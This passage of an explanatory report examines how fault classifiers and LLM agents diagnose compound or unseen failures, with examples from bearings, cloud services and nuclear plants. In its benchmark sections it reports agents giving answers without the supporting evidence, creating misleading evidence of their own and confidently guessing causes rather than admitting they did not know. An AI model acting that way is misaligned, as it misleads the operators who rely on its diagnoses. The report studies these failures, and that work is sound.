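No single document shows how much each of these reasons influenced plant owners. The lack of proof probably mattered a great deal, because an aid had certain costs but uncertain benefits. Better equipment made it harder to prove those benefits in actual use. DMA, for example, was designed to respond only to the 20 or 30 kinds of accident that would stop the coolant circulating or drain it away. It could run for years without a real accident to diagnose, so its owners would have to judge it on simulations of accidents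 that someone had already thought of.

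## Can a system trained on known faults diagnose a combination it has never seen?

The diagnosis programs of the 1980s relied on engineers to describe what each fault would look like. A data-driven program learns this from recorded examples, which saves much of that work. But those examples come from faults that somebody already knew about. In a normal accident, the operator has to diagnose a combination of faults that nobody has recorded.

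### How a classifier names a fault

Engineers collect sensor readings from a machine or simulator, both during normal operation and with each of several known faults. They cut the readings into short stretches, called windows, and label each one with the fault present. A learning program, often a neural network, reduces each window to a set of numbers called features and uses them to calculate a score for every known fault. During training, the program adjusts its calculations until the correct fault usually gets the highest score.

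Most of these programs are closed-set classifiers, which have to choose one entry from a fixed list. In the last step, the program usually uses a formula called softmax to convert its score for each entry into a probability, so that the probabilities add up to 100 percent.

Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise healthy bearings and bearings with one of three faults: damage to the inner ring, the outer ring, or the balls between them. It now receives vibration readings from a bearing with damage to both rings. The scores below are invented.

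| Possible answer | Score | Probability | Probability if every score doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| Inner-ring fault | 4 | 60% | 73% |
| Outer-ring fault | 3.5 | 37% | 27% |
| Ball fault | 0.5 | 2% | Under 0.1% |

The classifier reports an inner-ring fault. It assigns no probability to damage in both rings because that fault is not on its list, so an operator might read the 60 and 37 percent as doubt about which ring is damaged. If worse damage doubled every score, the classifier would become more confident in the same wrong answer. A high probability means that one fault on the list fits better than the others, but all of them may fit badly.

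In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) used recordings from 33 real bearings, 14 of which had two faults at once. When they left the two-fault recordings out of training, the closed-set classifier diagnosed every one as either healthy or a single fault. Conventional AI models for monitoring reactor coolant pumps in nuclear plants also often fail to detect faults that were missing from their training, according to Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Open-Set Fault Diagnosis for Reactor Coolant Pumps under Unknown Fault Conditions*.

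Engineers could add pairs to the list, but a large plant has far too many combinations to record them all.

### One detector for each fault

Vieira and colleagues instead trained a separate yes-or-no detector for each fault. The bearing in the example might then get 90 percent for the inner ring, 80 percent for the outer ring and 10 percent for the balls. These figures don't have to add up to 100, so the program can report two faults even if they never appeared together in its training data.

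The detectors averaged an AUROC score of 80.5 percent when the training data included pairs of faults and 74.8 percent when it did not. Guessing scores 50 percent on this measure, and a perfect detector scores 100. So the detectors lost some accuracy on unfamiliar pairs but could still name them, and they did best on damage to the inner ring and balls together.

But false alarms were frequent. To compare the two approaches fairly, Vieira and colleagues set each detector to raise a false alarm on about 16.55 percent of the samples without the fault it was meant to detect. If that rate applied to healthy bearings and the three detectors made mistakes independently, at least one would raise a false alarm on 42 percent of healthy bearings.

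These scores are lower than the near-perfect results common in this field, but many of those results are inflated. Vieira and colleagues tested one neural network on the most widely used set of bearing recordings. It scored 100 percent when the test included other recordings of the bearings used in training, but only about 63 percent on new bearings. The network had largely learned to recognise individual bearings. An earlier review found that 40 of 41 studies using this set had designs that could inflate scores in the same way.

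A system with a separate detector for each known fault can diagnose any combination of those faults, including ones it has never seen, as long as each fault still produces its usual symptoms when the others are present. It may fail when one fault hides or reverses another's symptoms, which is common in the accidents Perrow describes.

### Building compound faults from single ones

Engineers can also make artificial examples of compound faults. In *Multi-source Variable Decoupling Network for Compound Fault Diagnosis of Train Bogie*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2025) randomly mixed vibration recordings of single faults from a half-scale model of a train's wheel assembly, then trained a network to separate the mixtures. A second network, trained only on single faults, identified the fault in each separated signal.

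The tests used real compound faults that had not been in the training data. Accuracy was above 90 percent for an outer-ring fault with a roller fault in the axle box, and above 95 percent for an inner-ring fault with worn gear teeth in the gearbox. But each test was fairly easy, because it covered only one pair of faults and the network had trained on each fault in that pair. Every test sample also contained both faults, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the method would report a second fault that wasn't there.

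Xu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Inference for Generalized Zero-Shot Compound-Fault Diagnosis*, combined descriptions of faults instead of raw signals. They described each single fault with 28 statistics of its vibration, and each compound fault with a weighted average of the single-fault descriptions. A network used these descriptions to generate the features that a compound fault should have. To diagnose a new sample, the program compared it with the generated features to decide whether the fault was single or compound, then identified the specific fault.

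The training data covered healthy bearings and three single faults, but none of the four compound faults (the three pairs and all three faults together). With 400 training examples of each condition, accuracy was about 92 percent on the conditions in the training data and 83 percent on the compound faults. With 100 examples of each, the gap was 20 points, so more data on single faults helped with the compound ones. The program mistook between 4 and 9 percent of single-fault samples for compound faults, depending on the amount of training data.

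When the program was wrong, it tended to miss a fault. It diagnosed 17 percent of the samples with damage to both rings as inner-ring faults alone, and 27 percent of the triple faults as damage to just the two rings. An operator who received such a diagnosis would have a correct but incomplete explanation, and might stop looking for the remaining fault. The figure for known conditions may also be too high, because Xu and colleagues cut overlapping windows from a ten-second recording of each condition. In data like this, training and test samples can easily come from the same bearing.

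Signatures built this way may carry over to other machines. *LFC-DGNet* describes a program that learned single faults on one machine and created artificial compound features from them. It was 84 to 90 percent accurate on four other machines.

Mixing and averaging both rely on a compound fault resembling its parts. An average of two readings lies between them, so if one fault lowers a tank's level by 10 centimetres and another lowers it by 2, no weighted average of the two can describe a rising level. A network can adjust the average afterwards, but it cannot learn from single-fault recordings that the direction should reverse. These methods are therefore most reliable for faults whose effects add together, such as two sources of vibration, and least reliable for faults that change each other's effects.

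The best evidence on interacting faults comes from a benchmark based on a subway train's drive system, with a motor, a gearbox and two axle boxes. In *Dual-branch fusion framework with graph attention networks for compound fault diagnosis*, Mubarak, Gebremariam and colleagues (2026) gave their program a map of the physical connections between these parts. It correctly diagnosed 95.1 percent of single faults, 87.1 percent of compound faults within one component and 82.4 percent of compound faults spread across components. The map improved accuracy by 12.4 percentage points on faults spread across components, but gave no such advantage on the other two types. When faults were spread across components, their combined signature was far from the sum of their separate signatures, because vibrations travelling between components can partly cancel out.

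This result suggests that knowing how parts connect is most useful where faults interact. But it doesn't show that the program can diagnose combinations it has never seen. *Compound Fault Diagnosis for Train Transmission Systems Using Deep Learning* (2025) lists the benchmark's 42 fault labels, and the training data include at least some compound faults, such as one affecting both the gearbox and the left axle box.

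### Letting the program answer "unknown"

A program can also be useful without identifying the combination of faults, by warning that the readings are unlike any in its training data. The simplest way is to train a detector only on normal operation. It can then flag any combination that pushes the readings far enough from normal, including one that nobody anticipated.

Ohemeng and Sheldon (2026), in *Chi-Squared Detection of Physical Accident Signatures in Nuclear Power Plant Data*, tested such a detector on simulated accidents. It measures how far a set of 96 readings lies from the normal average, taking into account which readings usually move together. If pressure and temperature normally rise together, a rise in only one counts as abnormal even if neither value is extreme. The detector flagged 96.61 percent of accident samples, caught all 17 types of accident at some point, and raised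 false alarms on 0.98 percent of normal samples.

The accidents in this collection have large, distinct effects, which makes them easier to detect. When the researchers added a false drift of half a standard deviation to the sensors, the detector flagged only 1.5 percent of the samples, hardly more than its false-alarm rate. It could similarly miss a compound fault whose effects largely cancelled out. The detector also cannot tell one accident from another, which is what the crew at Three Mile Island most needed help with.

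An open-set program names the faults it was trained on and labels everything else "unknown". *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (Li, Atoui and Li, 2025) presents one for the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have long used as a benchmark. The plant has five main units, including a reactor and a condenser, and 52 measured or controlled variables (*Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control*, 2025).

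Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise normal operation and 12 faults. The same fault can look different at different production settings, so they divided the examples of each fault into clusters. They then measured how far the examples lay from the centre of their cluster and fitted a curve to the largest distances. When a new sample arrives, their program gives it a provisional label and finds the nearest cluster with that label. If the curve indicates that a genuine example would very rarely lie so far from the cluster's centre, the program changes the label to "unknown".

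The researchers held back one fault at a time: the loss of a raw material, random changes in the temperature of the condenser's cooling water, and a fault whose cause the benchmark does not disclose. Across 18 tests, the program was right 98.03 percent of the time. It accepted 1.28 percent of the unknown samples as known and rejected 1.12 percent of the known samples as unknown. Six earlier methods, including one that rejects answers with a low softmax probability, accepted more than half of the unknown samples on average.

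This is a strong result for new single faults, but the tests did not include combinations. The benchmark is also somewhat easier than a real plant. According to *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* (2021), researchers commonly leave out three of the benchmark's faults because these cause no observable change in the averages or variability of the readings. Li and colleagues also left them out.

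Nuclear accidents have proved harder. In *Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems* (2026), Aseeri withheld whole families of simulated accidents from a program's training. Ohemeng and Sheldon give the program's AUROC as 0.884, which means it would rate a randomly chosen withheld accident as stranger than a randomly chosen known one about 88 percent of the time. A standard distance measure scored 0.820.

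Aseeri also replaced the usual trial-and-error threshold with one that limits how often the program calls a known accident "unknown". Suppose engineers set aside 99 complete recordings of known accidents, the program gives each a strangeness score, and the engineers set the threshold at the 95th lowest score. A new recording of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and only five of those places are above the threshold, so it has at most a 5 percent chance of being called "unknown". The guarantee applies to a whole accident, however many times the program checks the readings. It fails if the plant has changed since the recordings, and it does not limit how many new kinds of accident the program mistakes for known ones.

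A combination of familiar faults may be harder to flag than an entirely new kind of accident. Aseeri cites earlier research showing that unfamiliar cases are hardest to detect when they are close to the training data, and a combination often resembles one of its parts. The program may then diagnose only that part, as the crew did when they settled on a burst tube.

When a program correctly labels a fault "unknown", someone still has to diagnose it. Mubarak and colleagues' program can mark an answer as low-confidence and refer it to a person. In a test on 252 cases recorded under different working conditions, it marked 86.5 percent of them. This avoided many overconfident mistakes, but people would have had to diagnose most of the cases themselves, so the program would have done very little to reduce U, the time needed to understand a failure.

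### How many alarms would be false?

Even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms when a program checks a plant continuously. Suppose a detector checks once a minute, with a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm each time. At 1,440 checks a day, it raises 1.44 false alarms a day on average, or 5,256 in ten years. If the plant has one accident of a kind the detector has never seen in that time, and the detector catches it, only one alarm in 5,257 is real.

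The published error rates are about ten times higher. The table shows what these rates would imply if they held in continuous normal operation, with a check each time new readings arrived.

| Detector | Time between checks | False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | In ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 1 minute | 0.1% | 1.44 | 5,256 |
| Li and colleagues | 3 minutes | 1.12% | About 5 | About 19,600 |
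| Ohemeng and Sheldon | 10 seconds | 0.98% | About 85 | About 309,000 |

The plant would hardly ever run if an AI operator shut it down at every alarm. If people investigated each alarm instead, they would soon expect the next one to be false too.

Engineers can require several alarms in a row. If false alarms in different minutes were independent, the chance of three in a row would be one in a billion, and ten years would probably pass without any. But whatever causes one false alarm, such as an unusual but harmless valve setting, often lasts for several minutes. If each false alarm had a 50 percent chance of continuing into the next minute, the detector would still give three in a row about 1,300 times in ten years. Requiring three alarms also adds two minutes to U. At Three Mile Island, the crew cut back the emergency cooling less than five minutes into the accident.

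A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real faults. A low false-alarm rate is also hard to prove. To average one false alarm in ten years, the detector in the example would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 5.3 million checks. Ohemeng and Sheldon had 302 normal samples, far too few to measure a rate that low.

False alarms are most likely when the plant is changing. The US Department of Energy's Light Water Reactor Sustainability Program (2023) explains that nuclear plants mostly run at or near full power, so detectors have little data on other power levels. The usual response at the time was to turn the detectors off while the power changed, so they missed any fault that occurred then. The Three Mile Island accident began with a sudden shutdown from nearly full power, so a detector managed this way would have been off when the relief valve stuck.

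A detector trained on normal operation can also learn to treat an existing fault as normal. One trained at Three Mile Island while the valve was leaking would have learned, as the crew had, that a hot drain pipe was ordinary.

### Combining learning with physics

Learned programs also tend to be less accurate outside the range of their training data. *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2026) tested a large model on operating conditions absent from its training. Accuracy was above 80 percent in most tests, compared with 20 percent for guessing. It fell mainly at the highest new speeds and loads, because some signs of a fault appear only at high speed and were missing from the training data.

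Physical equations can help because they still apply outside the recorded range. *Stacked graph attention network hypertuned by Heteroscedastic and Evolutionary Bayesian Optimization* lists combinations of physical models and deep learning among the main approaches to diagnosing nuclear faults. In one common arrangement, the equations predict the readings, as in model-based diagnosis, and the network learns from the differences between the predicted and actual readings. When the plant reduces power, both sets of readings change, so normal power changes should cause fewer false alarms.

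Suppose 100 kilograms of water enter a section of pipe every second, 88 flow out the far end, and the amount inside stays the same. Twelve kilograms a second must be escaping, whether through one leak or two, and whether or not anyone has recorded that combination before. The balance alone can't distinguish a single leak of 12 from leaks of 7 and 5, but separate balances for shorter lengths of pipe could locate the leaks. The network can then learn which pattern of differences between inflow and outflow each fault produces.

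Engineers can also put two faults into the equations together and calculate the result, instead of adding two recordings. The calculation can show one fault reversing the effect of another. This works for combinations that mixing and averaging cannot handle, provided the equations include the process that connects the faults. In a model of Three Mile Island that treated all the water in the primary circuit as liquid, the rising pressurizer level would have meant there was too much water, which is what the crew concluded.

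### Are new accidents made of familiar parts?

Most parts of a rare accident are common. Valves stick, people leave other valves closed, and water boils when its pressure falls. A program that has learned each part well might recognise them in a new combination, as people can understand a sentence they have never heard before. This is a reply to sceptics, who can argue that a program will never learn rare accidents from data because there are hardly any examples.

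Research on neural networks supports this reply only under certain conditions. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) shows that a network that combines parts correctly and one that doesn't can fit the same training data equally well, so engineers can't tell from a low training error which kind they have built. Something else has to favour the correct kind, such as a design with separate detectors or a map of connections. The chance of getting the correct kind falls sharply as the number of unseen combinations grows, and the other kind tends to respond to new inputs with answers it learned in training.

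*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) studied language models, so it applies to plants only by analogy. It found that models combine familiar skills in new ways if their training included compatible examples of those skills being used together. Teaching a previously withheld skill on its own was not enough for the more deeply layered tasks, and the models also needed examples that used it with other skills. For a plant, this would mean that separate recordings of a leak and of boiling water are less useful than even a few recordings of a leak that causes boiling.

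Davis-Besse had produced such recordings before the Three Mile Island accident. A program trained on them could have learned the pattern that misled the crew, even though blocked feedwater lines and other faults made the later accident different. So "never" is too strong for an accident whose important interaction has happened before, possibly at another plant and with less harm.

How well current programs would diagnose an interaction that has never happened before is harder to predict. The tests on unseen combinations used bearings and gears whose damage stayed the same during the recording. The tests on chemical and nuclear plants withheld single faults or types of accident from training. None of these tests withheld a combination in which one fault changed the course of another while the plant was running, so an accuracy of 83 or 90 percent on bearings is weak evidence of how well a program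 would diagnose such a combination in a reactor.

A program trained on separate recordings of cargo leaks and engine-room fires would not have learned that a leak could cause a fire, as it did on the *Dauntless Colocotronis*. At best, it could have reported unfamiliar conditions in the engine room, and only if someone had installed a sensor there that could detect oil vapour.

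## How well do AI agents diagnose failures and run plants today?

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools to gather information and take actions. It can look for information beyond the readings it is first given, while a classifier is limited to the readings its designers chose. On the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, an agent that received a strange reading from the engine room could have called up the ship's drawings and asked someone to check the pump room.

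Most of the evidence on how well agents diagnose failures comes from cloud computing, where engineers can break a test system without endangering anyone. Nuclear plants have started to use language models, but mainly to search documents.

### How an agent investigates

*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure on a train-booking website where customers cannot pay. The agent starts with only that complaint. It can look up which services the payment service depends on, pick the order service from the list and read its logs, which show that a database is refusing to save new records. The agent might reasonably suspect that someone has set the database to read-only. It can test this by checking the database's settings, then propose changing them back. Engineers call this process of tracing symptoms back to the original fault "root cause analysis".

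Most agents work in a loop, which *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) explains. The model writes down its reasoning, calls a tool, reads the result and reasons again. A classifier makes one calculation from a fixed set of readings, but the evidence an agent sees later depends on its earlier choices. De Kleer and Williams's program also chose what to measure next, by calculating which measurement would be most informative. An agent usually makes no such calculation and relies on what it learned from manuals, computer code and other text. This lets it combine very different kinds of evidence, such as an error message and a line of source code, and describe a fault that isn't on any list. But every step adds to U, the time needed to understand the failure, and a bad first guess can misdirect all the later steps.

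Vatankhah Barenji and Khoshgoftar (2025) argue in *Agentic AI for Autonomous Anomaly Management in Complex Systems* that agents could manage anomalies better than people. They write that human experts usually know one field well and have cognitive biases, whereas an agent can combine knowledge from several fields, notice faint patterns and make consistent decisions. They also want agents to carry out the response, which human experts still control in most systems. They base their argument on a review of 89 articles about agents and more than 52 about anomalies, not on an experiment.

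The point about several fields fits Three Mile Island, where the crew needed to know both how the valve's lamp was wired and how boiling water behaves. The point about biases is easier to test, and the results so far are less favourable.

### Finding one fault in a cloud service

In *OpenRCA* (2025), an early benchmark of recorded software failures, the best agent solved about 11 percent of cases. Later agents have done much better on other tests.

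Wang and colleagues built their test from two demonstration websites, a shop called OnlineBoutique with 11 services and a booking site called TrainTicket with 41. They introduced 754 faults of 57 types, one at a time, and confirmed that each had caused the expected damage. After each fault, they ran twelve diagnostic tools and saved the outputs, an average of 599 per fault for the shop and 1,708 for the booking site. An agent can call the tools in any order and receives the saved outputs, so every agent investigates the same failure.

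The agents had up to 20 steps to name both the faulty component and the type of fault. They chose from a list of allowed answers, so the benchmark does not test whether an agent would recognise a fault that is not on the list. The table gives the share of cases in which both parts of the answer were right, for six of the eleven models.

| Model | OnlineBoutique | TrainTicket | TrainTicket, hard faults only |
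|---|---|---|---|
| **GLM-5.1** | 78% | 53% | 0% |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Flash** | 73% | 63% | 22% |
| **GPT-5** | 68% | 68% | 0% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 67% | 58% | 0% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 66% | 62% | 0% |
| **Qwen3.5-Plus** | 59% | 64% | 29% |
| **Average of all eleven** | 59% | 49% | 6% |

The other five were Gemini 2.5 Flash and four more models from the Qwen family.

GPT-5 diagnosed 88 percent of the easy faults on TrainTicket and 89 percent of the medium ones, but none of the hard ones. Easy faults often leave a message that nearly identifies the cause, such as a failure to download a program. The hard faults were overloaded processors and slow or unreliable network connections. The slowness could spread between services that each looked healthy, and no message showed where it had begun. Mechanical faults in a plant, such as a stuck valve, are more like the hard faults because they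 don't produce error messages.

Even when an agent identified the right type of fault, it sometimes identified the wrong component. On TrainTicket, many services share a database, and when it fails, the errors appear in the logs of the services that use it. Qwen3.5-Plus named the right type of fault in 79 percent of cases but the right component in only 67 percent.

The best agents of December 2026 would probably score higher. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all came out in 2025. Their makers' strongest public models are now GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, which are more than a year newer.

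The software around a model also affects how well it diagnoses failures. Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 both in the simple loop and in Codex, OpenAI's software for running coding agents, and allowed up to 50 tool calls each time. Codex raised the model's accuracy from 81 to 86 percent on OnlineBoutique and from 55 to 67 percent on TrainTicket. On OnlineBoutique, it also used more than twice as much text per case, which required more computation.

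### Correct answers without the evidence

Wang and colleagues also listed the facts an investigator would need to confirm each diagnosis, allowing for different routes to the same conclusion. In 33.1 percent of the OnlineBoutique cases, GPT-5 gave the correct answer without collecting all the facts for any one route. These cases made up nearly half of its correct answers there. On TrainTicket, the figure was 29.4 percent of cases.

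The list might have been incomplete, so they checked 100 such investigations by GPT-5 and two other models. In 73 of them, the agent stopped at a revealing error message without looking for its source. In another 22, the evidence fitted more than one fault and the agent guessed. Only five reached the cause by a valid route missing from the list.

In one TrainTicket case, a service couldn't connect to its database because it was using port 34001 instead of 3306 (a port is a numbered connection point). The agent saw that the connection failed and correctly reported that the port number was wrong, but it never looked up the right one. Someone would still have had to find that number before repairing the service.

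This habit would be more dangerous with a compound fault, meaning two or more faults at once, because the first clear error message may explain only one of them. An agent that stopped there would give a correct but incomplete diagnosis, as some of the bearing classifiers did.

Codex reduced the problem considerably. With GLM-5.1, it collected complete evidence in 81 percent of TrainTicket cases, compared with 38 percent for the simple loop. The extra checking takes longer, as Codex made about 17 tool calls per TrainTicket case and the simple loop made about 10.

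Some agents created their own misleading evidence. For example, they tested a connection using the wrong port number and could then mistake the failed test for a symptom of the original fault. Isolating the steam generator misled the crew at Three Mile Island in much the same way. Some agents also overlooked missing information, taking an empty log to mean there was nothing to find, even though a component that has failed completely may write no logs.

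Wang and colleagues gave three models examples of successful past investigations that had begun with similar symptoms. With these examples, average accuracy rose from 70 to 79 percent on OnlineBoutique but fell from 58 to 56 percent on TrainTicket. Similar symptoms can have different causes, so an example can lead an agent towards a familiar but wrong explanation.

### Do agents avoid human biases?

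Riddell and colleagues examined the reasoning of six smaller models that companies can run on their own computers: two versions of Qwen 3, Llama 3.2, Llama 3.3, Command R+ and a reduced version of DeepSeek-R1. They gave the models alerts from two cloud systems and information about how each system's parts were connected. The researchers ran 48,000 diagnoses of 300 different faults, varying the model, method and form of input.

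The models did poorly. Each gave three possible diagnoses, and the best model included the correct component and fault type among them in 36 percent of cases on the smaller system and 9 percent on the larger one. Random guessing would have achieved 6 percent and 0.4 percent. Models that investigated step by step often did no better than when they were shown everything at once, and the smallest models did much worse because they repeated steps or ran out of turns.

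The researchers then used GPT-5 to look for 16 kinds of reasoning error in 3,073 of the records. They checked 30 of its assessments and closely agreed with them. Two of the errors most strongly linked to wrong answers were anchoring, in which a model settles on one explanation too early, and failing to drop a belief that later evidence contradicts. A correct diagnosis was at least 45 percent less likely when either error was present. Difficult cases may have caused both the poor reasoning and the wrong answers, so the comparison does not show how much accuracy would improve if a model avoided these errors.

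Even so, the models made the same errors as the crew at Three Mile Island. Vatankhah Barenji and Khoshgoftar's claim that agents escape human biases is wrong for these models. It may be less wrong for the leading models of December 2026, which are far more capable. But those models also learn from human writing, so there is no strong reason to assume the biases have gone.

More information did not always help either. The alerts came from logs, numerical measurements and traces, which record the path of each request through the system. Removing the traces improved the accuracy of the full diagnosis by up to about 7 percentage points. The models had focused on which service called which and neglected other connections, such as two services running on the same machine. An AI operator that could read every instrument at once would still have to decide which readings matter.

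Older automatic methods also did poorly when they relied on traces. In *Beyond Microservices*, Scheinert, Becker and colleagues (2026) tested 24 of these methods, none of them AI agents, on a computing service that runs language models. The two that relied on traces largely failed, and the two that combined several kinds of data did best. Much of the work in such a service happens inside one component or over direct links between processors, so a trace does not show it. The researchers concluded that existing diagnostic tools do not carry over to this kind of system. Agents might adapt more easily because they can read about an unfamiliar system.

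### Interacting faults and the clock

Wang and colleagues and Riddell and colleagues each introduced only one fault at a time, so their tests did not cover interacting faults, and agents lost no marks for assuming a single cause. Both teams acknowledge that real systems can have several faults at once. The tests are still harder than identifying a damaged bearing, because a single fault can spread through many services.

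The tests also had no deadline. Wang and colleagues limited the number of steps, but the time each step took did not affect the score. The saved replies never changed, so the failure did not get worse while the agent was thinking. Some other benchmarks, including AIOpsLab and ITBench, use live systems. These are more realistic, but the same fault can be more severe in one run than in the next, which makes comparisons between agents less reliable.

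Riddell and colleagues report that their 48,000 runs took 228 days of computing time, or about seven minutes per run. That is long enough to matter in a tightly coupled plant. At Three Mile Island, the crew cut back the emergency cooling less than five minutes into the accident. Seven minutes is only a rough guide, though, because the models ran on the researchers' own processors and faster equipment would reduce the delay.

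A benchmark for normal accidents would need failures that continue to develop while the agent diagnoses them. It could then count a diagnosis as a success only if it came early enough for an action to work before serious harm occurred. An agent with 90 percent accuracy could score lower than one with 70 percent if the more accurate agent usually answered too late.

Real incidents include failures that spread and combine. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) collected 950 incident reports published by Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. It removed the sentences that revealed the cause and asked eight models to work out the cause from the title and a short summary. The models had no tools, so this tested reading rather than investigation. The results are broken down by company, not by type of failure, so they do not show whether cascading failures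 were harder to diagnose.

The team checked by hand 375 answers from GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a reduced version of DeepSeek-R1. Only 26.4 percent were correct, and seven matched the engineers' explanations precisely. The team instead scored GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study, by how closely its wording resembled the engineers' explanations, which is a poor measure of whether a diagnosis is right. One answer scored well for saying that a file-upload failure probably came from a "backend service, API, or database", when the real cause was a change to the settings of a load balancer, which distributes requests among computers.

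A human expert could not have worked that out from the summary either, so the low score is weak evidence of how well an agent with tools would do. It better shows how models behave when they have too little information to support an answer.

### Do agents know when they do not know?

Tran and colleagues checked 276 wrong answers. In 260 of them, the model gave a wrong explanation, and in the other 16 it declined to name a cause because of insufficient evidence. They had asked the model for a cause, which may have encouraged guessing, but an operator in an emergency would ask for one too.

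*Cloud-OpsBench* cannot test this ability well because "I cannot tell" is never the right answer. Wang and colleagues rejected 46 of their 800 candidate faults because the symptoms were unstable or could not support a diagnosis, and they kept a case only if the saved replies contained all the evidence needed. This selection makes the scoring fair.

The company Artificial Analysis measures guessing directly with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. It calculates how often a model gave a wrong answer, instead of admitting that it did not know, among the questions it did not answer correctly. The GPT figure below comes from the company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the other three from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

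| Model | How often it guessed when it did not know |
|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra**, maximum effort | 59% |
| **Claude Opus 5.5**, maximum effort | 50% |
| **Gemini 4 Carbon**, high effort | 11% |
| **Gemini 4 Argon** | 4% |

The range shows that frequent guessing is not an unavoidable feature of language models. But a low rate does not by itself make a model's answers more reliable. Let a be the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and g the guessing rate. The share of its answers that are wrong is then:

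(1 − a)g ÷ [a + (1 − a)g]

If a model knows 80 percent of the answers and guesses on 59 percent of the rest, about 13 percent of the answers it gives will be wrong. If another knows only 40 percent and guesses on 11 percent of the rest, the figure is about 14 percent. An answer from either model deserves about the same trust, but the second model would give no answer much more often, on more than half of the questions.

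A test of factual knowledge is also quite different from a diagnosis, because it measures only whether a model can recall a fact. In a failing plant, another instrument may supply the missing fact, so a good agent should look for it before giving up. The agent may also have every relevant fact and still be unable to choose between two faults that produce the same readings.

A low guessing rate does not protect against false beliefs. A model that had learned the Three Mile Island crew's mistaken rule about the pressurizer would not be guessing when it applied it. The test is therefore most useful as a warning, because a model that often invents answers to factual questions may well invent causes for failures too. A low rate does not show that a model can recognise a failure it misunderstands.

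If an agent takes ten minutes to report that it cannot find the cause, the crew has ten minutes less to find it themselves. A more useful agent would report early which explanations were still possible and which reading would distinguish between them. None of these tests measured whether agents did this.

### Language models in nuclear plants

Nuclear companies mostly use language models to find information. In August 2026, Atomic Canyon made its NIVA assistants available to commercial nuclear plants across the United States after a six-month trial. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes one assistant that answers questions using regulations, industry guidance and technical reports, and another that searches records of past events by meaning as well as by keyword. Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors, was among the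 early users.

Searching past events addresses the problem Perrow described, that warnings were lost among thousands of others. Before the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer revising the procedure for leaks could have asked such an assistant about cases in which the pressurizer level rose as the pressure fell. It might have found the report on Davis-Besse.

The assistant would have been less useful during the accident, because someone would have had to ask it the right question. A crew that believed a steam generator tube had burst would probably have asked about burst tubes. World Nuclear News gives no figures for how often the assistants find the right record.

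Advising operators on a fault would be a further step. Atomic Canyon was developing a troubleshooting assistant and planned to begin a trial later in 2026. Troubleshooting can include ordinary maintenance, where an engineer has days to check a suggestion, so a successful trial might not show that the assistant could help a control room crew within minutes.

Controlling the equipment is a much larger step. In September 2026, Patel's article *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* reported that engineers at Purdue University had adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, the first such experiment in the US. But the summary of the test does not mention AI, and an ordinary feedback controller, which works on the same principle as a thermostat, can also adjust a reactor's power. The report is therefore not good evidence that an AI operator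 has run a reactor.

The clearest example of a language model producing control commands comes from a simulator. In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a very small model, with 360 million adjustable values, to change the power of a simulated pressurized water reactor. Given the present and desired power, the model outputs six numbers that specify how two groups of control rods should move, including their positions, timing and speed.

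Several different movements can produce the same power, so the researchers did not score the model on how closely it copied an example. They entered its command into the simulator and measured the final power. They repeated this 2,000 times for each version of the model:

| | 1,000 training examples | 100,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Final power within 1 percent of the target** | 6.0% of runs | 92.0% of runs |
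| **Average error in final power** | 10.05% | 0.61% |

With 100,000 examples, none of the 2,000 runs missed the target by more than 10 percent. With that many runs, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 0.15 percent. At that rate, a plant that changed power once a day would have one about every two years.

The task was also much simpler than operating a plant. Every run began with the rods in the same positions. The model gave one command and received no further readings, so it could not correct a mistake as the power changed. In 76 percent of runs it moved only the second group of rods, although only 30 percent of its training examples had done so. Lee and colleagues see this as a sign that the model had discovered the most reliable method, but the method is reliable only while that group of rods can move.

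Lee and colleagues say their results do not cover abnormal operation or faulty sensors, and they propose the model as one part of a larger system with independent checks. No run tested whether the model would detect a stuck rod or a false power reading.

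## Can simulation find dangerous interactions before they happen?

In a simulator, engineers can jam a control rod or falsify a sensor's readings as often as they like without endangering anyone. They can also do both at once to see whether the faults combine into something worse. The crew at Three Mile Island could have learned from their training simulator that a leak at the top of the pressurizer makes the water level rise, if the simulator had represented such a leak correctly.

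### How a digital twin works

A digital twin is a computer model of a particular physical system, updated with live measurements. It represents one plant as it is now, including faults such as a leaking valve, while an ordinary simulator represents a plant in some typical condition.

The twin's program works in a cycle. It uses the model to predict the state the plant should have reached since the last readings, then moves that prediction part of the way towards the new readings:

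corrected estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

K is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the reading gets. In the simplest form of a common method, the Kalman filter, K is the prediction's error variance divided by the sum of the prediction's and the reading's error variances. Suppose the model predicts 5.0 metres of water in a tank, the gauge reads 4.6, and the gauge's error variance is three times the model's. K is then 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 0.25, and the estimate becomes 4.9 metres. The program can then run the model from that estimate, faster than real time, to predict what will happen next.

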